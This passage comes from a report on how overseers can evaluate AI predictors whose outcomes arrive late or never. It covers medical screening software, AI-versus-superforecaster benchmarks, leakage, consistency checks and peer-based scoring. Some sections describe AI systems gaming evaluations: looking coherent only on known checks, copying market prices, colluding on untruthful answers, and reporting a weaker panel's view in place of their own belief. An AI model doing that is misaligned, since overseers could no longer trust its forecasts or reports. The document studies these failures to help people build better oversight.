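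*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a gentler option, learning from cases in which doctors had no AI forecast or gave treatment despite a bad one. Nobody loses care this way. But a doctor who treats a patient against the forecast often has a reason, such as signs of strength that are missing from the model's data. Those patients will probably do better than others with the same forecast would have done.

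The one-sided record in screening presents a similar choice. It would be wrong to biopsy thousands of women with normal mammograms just to grade the software. A programme could instead offer MRI scans to a random sample of them, since *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes MRI as more sensitive than mammography. But only about 1.5 women per 1,000 in MASAI's AI group had an interval cancer. Even 5,000 scans would include only about eight such women, and the scans would cause their own false alarms and overdiagnosis.

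### What regulators ask developers to monitor

Regulators' guidance has focused more on accuracy than on patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency as they stood in early 2024. The FDA's guiding principles call for monitoring after a product is in use. They also allow developers to describe certain updates in advance instead of seeking a new approval for each one. The European agency's paper on AI in the development and use of medicines recommends planned monitoring too. Both agencies focused mainly on monitoring predictive performance, and the radiotherapy model would have passed most such checks.

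Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that monitoring patients' outcomes and changes in treatment may sometimes be justified, but that comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced is unreliable because other things change at the same time. UCSF's *New Mammography Tools* reports that three researchers have called for a clear standard for assessing new mammography technology because its effects on patients are uncertain.

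For screening software, such a standard would have to cover interval cancers. A developer who updates the software every year will never have a two-year record for the version in use. A programme can at least store the software version and risk score with each mammogram, match them with the cancer registry two years later, and report interval cancers separately for each version. The registry adds further delay. MASAI's researchers allowed six months for it to record every case, and at the interim stage they had to check the records of recalled women by hand because the registry was behind.

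## AI forecasts of world events: comparing with humans while outcomes are pending

Forecasts about politics, economics or technology may be resolved next week or in ten years, whereas a cancer screening programme knows roughly when the cancers it missed will come to light. AI systems have only recently matched the best human forecasters in this field, so an overseer can still find people whose judgment is about as good as the AI's. Finding out which forecasts better is much harder, because many of the questions she cares about don't have answers yet.

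Two groups of people serve as the human standard. Superforecasters have long records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and a company called Good Judgment sells their forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has its own team of "Pros". In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, writing for Good Judgment, insists that the two groups are not interchangeable. He says that superforecasting is a team process and that the company considers people for certification only if they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site.

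### Two live tests

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose questions are all about events that have not happened yet. New questions are added every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, which software generates from data series. For each of these, a forecaster gives up to eight probabilities, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar contract works as a 36% forecast. Forecasts are graded by Brier score as the answers come in, and the two halves count equally toward the overall score.

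In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 of these questions. The median of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same questions. The superforecasters have not taken part since.

FutureEval, run by Metaculus, brings its Pros back for each contest. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not see. If it had chosen them on the shared 99, it would have picked the luckiest bots along with the best. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, and the head-to-head score is

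$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A negative average means that the Pros did better. At −20, the bots typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and at −1.25 they gave it about 1% less.

### A gap too small to measure

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest.

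| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck, but an overseer can learn almost nothing from the change from spring to summer. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap, but the interval implied by its p-value is wider, so the estimate is less precise.

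The spring interval also shows how long it would take to detect a small real lead. Its half-width of 3.62 is about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.82. Multiplying by $\sqrt{99}$ gives a standard deviation of about 18 points from question to question. To have an 80% chance of finding a true lead of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times 18}{\delta}\right)^2$$

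questions. A lead of 5 points takes about 100 questions, so one season is enough. A lead of 1.25 points takes more than 1,600. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that is over five years, by which time the bots in the first season would be long obsolete. If the true lead is 0.26 points, the evaluator needs close to 38,000 questions.

Most overseers need to know that the bots are not much worse than the Pros, not who is ahead by a point. The spring result shows this reasonably well, since even at the bottom of the interval, the bots give the true outcome only about 5% less probability than the Pros do. MASAI's researchers reasoned the same way when they aimed to rule out a large increase in interval cancers rather than prove a decrease.

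The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, a split that luck would produce only about one time in 100, but the bots made up for it by winning some questions by large margins. The Pros' many narrow wins could mean that they knew more, or just that they stated bolder probabilities, because a count of wins is not a proper score. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 99%. The second comes closer to the outcome nine times in ten, but scores 14 points a question lower on average because she loses so many points when the event doesn't happen.

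Individual Pros are still hard for bots to beat. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Bots score better in teams, but only if the other bots are good. The best spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pros alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Bots also appeared to do better on the 21 numerical questions (3.47) than on the nine multiple-choice ones (−5.02), but these samples are small.

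The Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and machines, has brought AI more publicity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) listed the Cup among the places where AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance. De Neufville, who works with a forecasting start-up whose bot came third in the spring Cup, compares such results to exhibition matches. With hundreds of entrants, the winner has usually had luck as well as skill.

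Rankings in the Cup also reward answering more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that one of the site's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, in the top 7%. But it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group.

### The superforecasters of 2024

In early July, Alexander (2026) declared in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that machines had caught up with the best human forecasters. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, Cassi AI's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from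 xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system was now the first to rank above them on market questions.

A high p-value can come from equal skill or from a test too weak to detect a difference. The institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

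Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the race "ended two years ago", since the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from July 2024. Hatch also quotes the institute's confirmation that none of the superforecasters' questions were among those given to newer models.

ForecastBench tries to address this gap by adjusting scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that, for market questions, the benchmark takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on a different, later set of questions, is −0.0220. Lower is better, so Cassi ranks first.

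Comparing humans and AI forecasters by how much each improved on the market price is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat in both cases. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade on them, the price has become harder to beat and the comparison favours the humans. If the newer questions leave more room for improving on the price, it favours the AI forecasters. Dominus checked part of the second possibility. Forecasters tend to improve on the market price more when it is near 50%, but correcting for the humans' mix of prices changed the humans' score by only 0.0006, in their favour.

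Comparing published scores from different months is less reliable. ForecastBench converts the adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all market questions, which had increased.

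Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, also complains that the 2024 superforecasters worked "largely alone" and hardly updated their forecasts, when discussion and updating are central to their method. The complaint about updating is fair, since a single forecast can't show how well people react to news. But the complaint about teamwork is overstated, because Karger and colleagues report that halfway through the nine-day exercise the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and discuss them.

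Human baselines also become outdated because people now forecast with AI assistance. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. A buyer choosing between human and machine forecasts should compare the machine with people who use every available tool. But if those people rely on the same models, their agreement with the machine is no longer independent evidence that it is right.

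The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have reported results by early December. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, was still citing the July comparison on 19 November. Until new results arrive, the best support for the parity claim is FutureEval, which avoids the problems of an old baseline. Its Pros are a different group from the superforecasters, but the two tests have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion for short-range questions.

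### Forecasting or copying the price

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the deadline, so a model can do respectably on market questions by repeating a price that other people set. The institute reported earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's only expert human group. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute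 singled it out for its high score on market questions, and the new test reused much of the same data.

The adjusted score compares forecasters with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price they were shown. This makes the test stricter than Dominus describes, since it refers to a comparison with the price shown. Dominus also used published index values to estimate what an entrant would score by submitting the older price unchanged. About a quarter of the leaderboard entries scored higher, though without a significance test, some may just have been lucky.

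On market questions, the institute's own simple baseline models score 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse. The top entrants are far more elaborate systems that search for news, and these figures don't show how well they would do without the price.

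A forecaster can come close to the market price without copying it. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, but on half of all market questions the price is already within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

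Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided Alaska race. Nearly 40% of that gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave him 43%. All 16 results came from one election night, so a national swing could have helped many of the forecasts at once.

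Forecasters can't earn a trading profit just by copying market prices. Alexander met a start-up founder who said that his AI had turned \$35 into \$2 million on the Kalshi prediction market in seven months. A trader with no edge has at most one chance in 57,000 of doing that. The result is impressive unless tens of thousands of people tried, and those who lost their money had no reason to tell Alexander.

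If a question has a liquid market, an overseer can read the price for free, and a system that repeats it adds little. But many policy questions have no market, and for those the overseer needs to know how well the system forecasts without a price. The ordinary leaderboard doesn't show this. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for forecasts made without prices, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that one.

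### Why tests on past events mislead

An evaluator could avoid waiting by asking a model about past events. Weather researchers do this routinely but still struggle to keep the test years out of the training data. Language models are much harder to test this way because they are trained on text about all kinds of subjects. Karger and colleagues point out that a model's estimated knowledge cutoff may be wrong, and that later stages of training can add newer information. Instructing a model to ignore what it knows does not work either. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore answers they knew and models that did not know them.

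Web search is a second way for answers to leak, because a page that appears to date from before the event may include later edits. In one test on 177 past Metaculus questions, an AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. Critics suspected that search results had revealed some answers. The developers had also recalibrated the AI's forecasts but not the crowd's. Without recalibration, the AI scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

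Even a small leak can reverse a close result. Another system, AIA Forecaster, had a reported score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found that 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. If a leak gives away the answer, the system can score close to 0 on that question, so leaks on fewer than 3% of questions would account for the whole lead. Each question may involve several searches, so the share of questions affected could well be higher than 1.65%. In a live test, the system did about as well as the market, but its developers said the test's 64 questions were too few to show which was better.

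Past events are still useful for developing forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several teams that tuned their systems on old questions, with a strict cut-off date, later did well in live contests. But it concludes that only live tests should count as evidence that an AI matches the best humans.

### The questions that resolve first

In a live test, the answers can't leak to forecasters because the events haven't happened yet, but the questions are mostly short-range. FutureEval's spring contest ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, and all of its scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, resolved by the end of May. The contest therefore provides no evidence about forecasts made more than five months ahead.

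ForecastBench includes questions about the distant future, but their outcomes are not yet known. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026. The dataset questions in that entry have eight resolution dates, and only the first two, at seven and 30 days, had passed when the institute published its parity claim on 16 July. By then, the superforecasters' forecasts had come due at five dates, the latest a year ahead. The difficulty adjustment therefore has to account for differences in how far ahead the forecasts reach, as well as differences in the questions. The institute also reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. New systems usually join that leaderboard about ten days after submission, when only their seven-day forecasts can have come due.

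Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions resolved so far favour AI because they are short-range and rich in data, while those that depend more on judgment are still pending. Only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved two years later.

Early answers can also be a biased sample. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within four years, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the period. After one year about five questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" until its deadline. On those five, an alarmist who said 90% scores far better than a forecaster who correctly said 20%, and the order reverses only when the rest resolve. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, except that here the cases where the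 event happened are selected by when questions resolve. An evaluator can prevent this bias by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if it resolved early. ForecastBench's dataset questions don't have this problem because they resolve on fixed dates.

The benchmark's original design scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by comparing them with the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives an early score, and crowds usually move towards the truth as the date approaches. But until a question resolves, the best score goes to whoever agrees with the crowd. Forecasts that correctly disagree with the crowd would be the most valuable to an overseer, yet they score badly until the crowd changes its mind.

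Policymakers often ask questions that are conditional as well as long-range, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. Nobody can grade a forecast of that effect unless the government introduces a mandate, and even then the number of deaths without it remains unknown. Alexander says that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his November essay and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. People there told him that the systems are probably still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now building a test around Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can grade conditional and causal forecasts directly. Failure in the game would warn overseers about a system, but success would be only weak evidence that it can forecast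 the effects of real policies.

### Accuracy by time horizon

Across 3,175 resolved market questions, Dominus found that prices from ten days before the due date scored about 10% worse than prices on the due date, with Brier scores of 0.0843 and 0.0767. How quickly accuracy falls must depend on the subject, since a ten-day delay matters much more just before an election than ten years before one.

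The evidence on how well people forecast at longer ranges is mixed. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the ForecastBench paper whose research identified the first superforecasters, wrote in his 2015 book *Superforecasting* that the accuracy of experts in his earlier study declined towards chance about five years ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can be well calibrated across a million cases and still be poor on the few long-range ones. Good calibration also doesn't show that the crowd could tell one case from another, since the forecaster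 who says 30% every day can be well calibrated too.

There is even less evidence on how AI's accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. The main results that Karger and colleagues report for 2024 combine forecasts made seven, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead into one score, so an overseer can't tell from them whether the superforecasters' lead over AI grew or shrank at longer horizons. Either is plausible. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies and detailed analysis, which might help most when there is no recent news to go on. Hatch expects machines to do well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but few questions about the next decade meet those conditions.

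Forecasts of AI progress provide a test over a somewhat longer period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Alexander says that AI forecasters have made the same mistake as the top humans. He reports that in summer 2026, forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes, that year. These misses all come from one fast-moving trend, so they are closer to one failure than to dozens. They still show that people with excellent records on geopolitics can be wrong in the same direction for a year and a half on another subject.

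Some organisations nevertheless already use AI for long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of AI forecasts of catastrophes and justifies it partly by citing the July parity result. For the newest systems, that result is based on forecasts a few weeks old.

An overseer who wants to rely on a system's forecasts several years ahead should ask how much better it does at each horizon than forecasts that just use the historical frequency. If that advantage is close to zero at six months, she has little reason to trust the five-year forecasts. She has some reason to be hopeful if it is still high at a year, but no measurement beyond that point. She can also have the system record long-range forecasts now and keep the exact version that made them. ForecastBench has been collecting ten-year forecasts since July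 2024. The first come due in 2034, when they can be used to score models from GPT-4o's generation.

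## Checks that can be made before the outcome is known

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), waiting for outcomes is still the most trustworthy way to evaluate a forecaster. But few decision-makers can wait ten years for an outcome, so researchers have looked for checks that can be made before then. An overseer can look for contradictions among a predictor's forecasts, compare them with other forecasters', or score the predictor on nearer events that should correlate with the distant one.

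### Looking for contradictions

An overseer may not know whether Argentina will win the football World Cup, but she knows it must get through the group stage to win. If a predictor gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues built a general test on this idea. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each question separately, and checks whether its answers fit that relation. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

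Consistency checks have exposed errors in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela made an error that even a beginner could notice, giving Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black made the move Leela had recommended.

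Giving the chess engine Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to provoke contradictions, and it found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

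They then asked two OpenAI models questions about future events. The table gives the share of tests that produced a serious contradiction. For an event and its negation, this means two probabilities whose sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2. In the last column, GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
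| An event and its negation | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| The same question reworded | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42% | 16% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule for two related events | 69% | 59% | 69% |

These models are from 2023 and their failure rates are out of date, but the last column is still relevant. Coaching GPT-4 on one check nearly eliminated that kind of contradiction without improving its results on the other checks, so a developer can make a model look coherent on whichever checks the overseer is known to use.

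The same method works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record made better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which is a fault whatever the right decision was.

### Betting against a contradiction

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how serious a contradiction between forecasts is by how much a bettor could win from it for certain. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and will trade contracts that pay \$1 at those prices. A bettor sells her one contract of each kind and collects \$1.10. Exactly one of the contracts will pay out, so he pays her \$1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

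In the paper's version, the bettor trades with an automatic market maker whose prices move as he trades. Moving the price of a contract from $a$ to $p$ earns him $\ln(p/a)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-a}$ if it does not. Let the forecaster's probabilities be $a$ for the event and $b$ for its negation, and let the bettor move them to $p$ and $1-p$. His total profit is

$$\ln\frac{p^2}{a(1-b)}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-a)b}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

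Raising $p$ increases the first and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. Solving for that $p$ gives a profit of

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. The bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.01 by moving the event's price to 0.55. Paleka and colleagues counted a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a guaranteed profit of 0.057. The measure is therefore stricter about probabilities near 0 or 1, which suits an overseer who worries about rare disasters.

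The Brier score gives a similar guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't. If she changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, the sum of her two penalties falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. The sum is still 0.405 if it happens and 0.605 if it doesn't. Removing a contradiction this way always lowers the total penalty, but it corrects only the small part of the error that the contradiction exposed.

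### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models of 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the questions had resolved by the time of the study, so they could compare each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. The best guide was a check on conditional forecasts, which must satisfy

$$\Pr(A)\times\Pr(B\mid A)=\Pr(A\text{ and }B).$$

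Violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and at 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The negation check did much worse, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves less on negations tended to be slightly less accurate.

The figure of 0.92 is the highest of ten checks on a small group of forecasters, so it probably flatters the method. Combining the guaranteed profits from all ten gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Much of the link may simply be that better models are better at everything. (A second way of measuring contradictions, based on how far they exceed random noise, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

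Paleka and colleagues also tried replacing a model's forecasts with the bettor's corrected prices. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved.

Forecasts can be perfectly consistent without containing any information about the events. For example, a forecaster could treat all events as independent coin tosses, giving 50% to each event, 25% to any two together and 50% to one given the other. If the events are logically unrelated, these forecasts never contradict one another.

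#### Newer models

Later work has trained models to be accurate and then checked whether they also became more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, rewarding accurate and well-calibrated answers. The model became more consistent on long-range questions overall, but did worse on the simple negation check.

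Stronger systems still give contradictory forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). They then compared ways of reconciling its forecasts on related questions. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

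| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, probabilities that must sum to 1 | Change in violations, one event implying another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

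If an overseer had ranked these methods by consistency, the only one that made the forecasts less accurate would have tied for first. The best method used the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the number. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7%. Yuan and colleagues illustrate why with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if 40% was right for the first question, the change makes that forecast worse, and only the evidence behind the two numbers can show which to keep. The method also learned partly from resolved questions, so it reduces the need for outcomes but doesn't remove it.

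### Scoring forecasters against each other

An overseer can also reward a forecaster based on what other forecasters report, instead of comparing the forecaster with itself. An AI system would receive this reward in training. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes. The simplest rewards people when their answers match, as in a game where two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore discourages people from reporting what only they know.

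Peer prediction tries to solve this by treating each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer. Suppose that 20% of dams are unsafe, and that an inspector sees a fault in 80% of unsafe dams and in 10% of safe ones. If she sees a fault, the chance that a second inspector will also see one is 57%. If she doesn't, it is 14%. The overseer converts her report into the matching probability $q$ and charges her

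$$(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the second inspector reports a fault and 0 otherwise. An inspector who has seen a fault expects a penalty of 0.25 if she reports it and 0.43 if she hides it. One who has seen no fault expects 0.12 for saying so and 0.30 for inventing one. Honesty is the best reply if the other inspector is honest, and if both of them and the overseer agree on all the starting probabilities.

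The two inspectors can do even better by never reporting a fault. Each then loses about 0.02 per dam, compared with an average of 0.15 for honest reports. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people played a simple game of this kind many times. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, while a group on a fixed wage was more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed wage because cheating was unusually easy and honesty took no effort. But a training process that searches for high rewards might find the same strategy.

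#### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the overseer to know the starting probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. In a standard version, someone who gives answer $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j\bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share of respondents who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is her prediction of that share, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The second term rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The first rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected.

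Suppose a large group of inspectors examines an unsafe dam. About 80% see a fault, but the average prediction of that share is only 43%, because those who saw nothing expect few faults. Reporting a fault scores about 0.6 on the first term, and reporting none scores about −0.9. An inspector who has seen a fault expects faults to be more common than the average inspector does, so she should expect her honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. This holds if there are many inspectors with the same starting beliefs and the others answer honestly.

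Here too, Lehmann notes, some dishonest strategies earn at least as much as honesty. The experiments are also hard to interpret, because in most of them the experimenters told participants that honest answers would earn the most. This made people more honest, but it probably would have done so under any scoring rule. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these schemes for science, policy or business.

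### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring is simpler and relies on forecasters with good reputations. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with strong track records into two separate teams. Each forecaster's prize grows as

$$(f-m)^2$$

shrinks, where $f$ is her forecast and $m$ is the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and reach the same answer that careful work has led her to, her best reply is her honest estimate.

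The two teams could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all repeat a figure from a quick web search, or all do serious research. In each case, none of them gains by changing alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, the lazy options stop working, because the others have to match her answer. This still requires them to expect that serious research will lead everyone to the same number.

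If a predictor that knows more than its peers believes a disaster has a 30% chance but expects the other team's median to be 5%, it scores best by reporting 5%. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But this doesn't help with a conclusion that only the predictor can reach, so training a superior AI system on this score would teach it to imitate the weaker panel.

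#### The experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with real outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win the same prizes in a lottery.

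| Group | Median error, central forecast only | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are on a standardised scale, where lower is better. On central forecasts, the two competing groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery group. On the full range, the group scored on outcomes did slightly but significantly better (p = 0.03). The two competing groups spent similar amounts of time on the task, so the panel was about as good an incentive as the actual outcomes.

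Lehmann points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of experts who were much better than they were and were themselves competing on accuracy. The experiment therefore supports using strong forecasters to motivate weaker ones. An overseer whose predictor is better than every human has the reverse problem, since she has no such panel and must motivate the stronger forecaster.

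In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Lehmann reports that the teams' median answers were fairly similar. This agreement could not confirm the estimates, because nobody can observe such effects.

### A market that settles itself

An ordinary prediction market pays out when the event is decided. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays according to the last participant's forecast. People forecast one after another, each seeing all earlier forecasts, and after each forecast the market closes with some small probability. If a participant moves the probability of an event from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and the final forecast is $r$, she receives

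$$r\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Someone who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.16 if the market closes at 70% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 40%. The last few participants receive a flat fee because too few forecasts come after theirs to judge them by.

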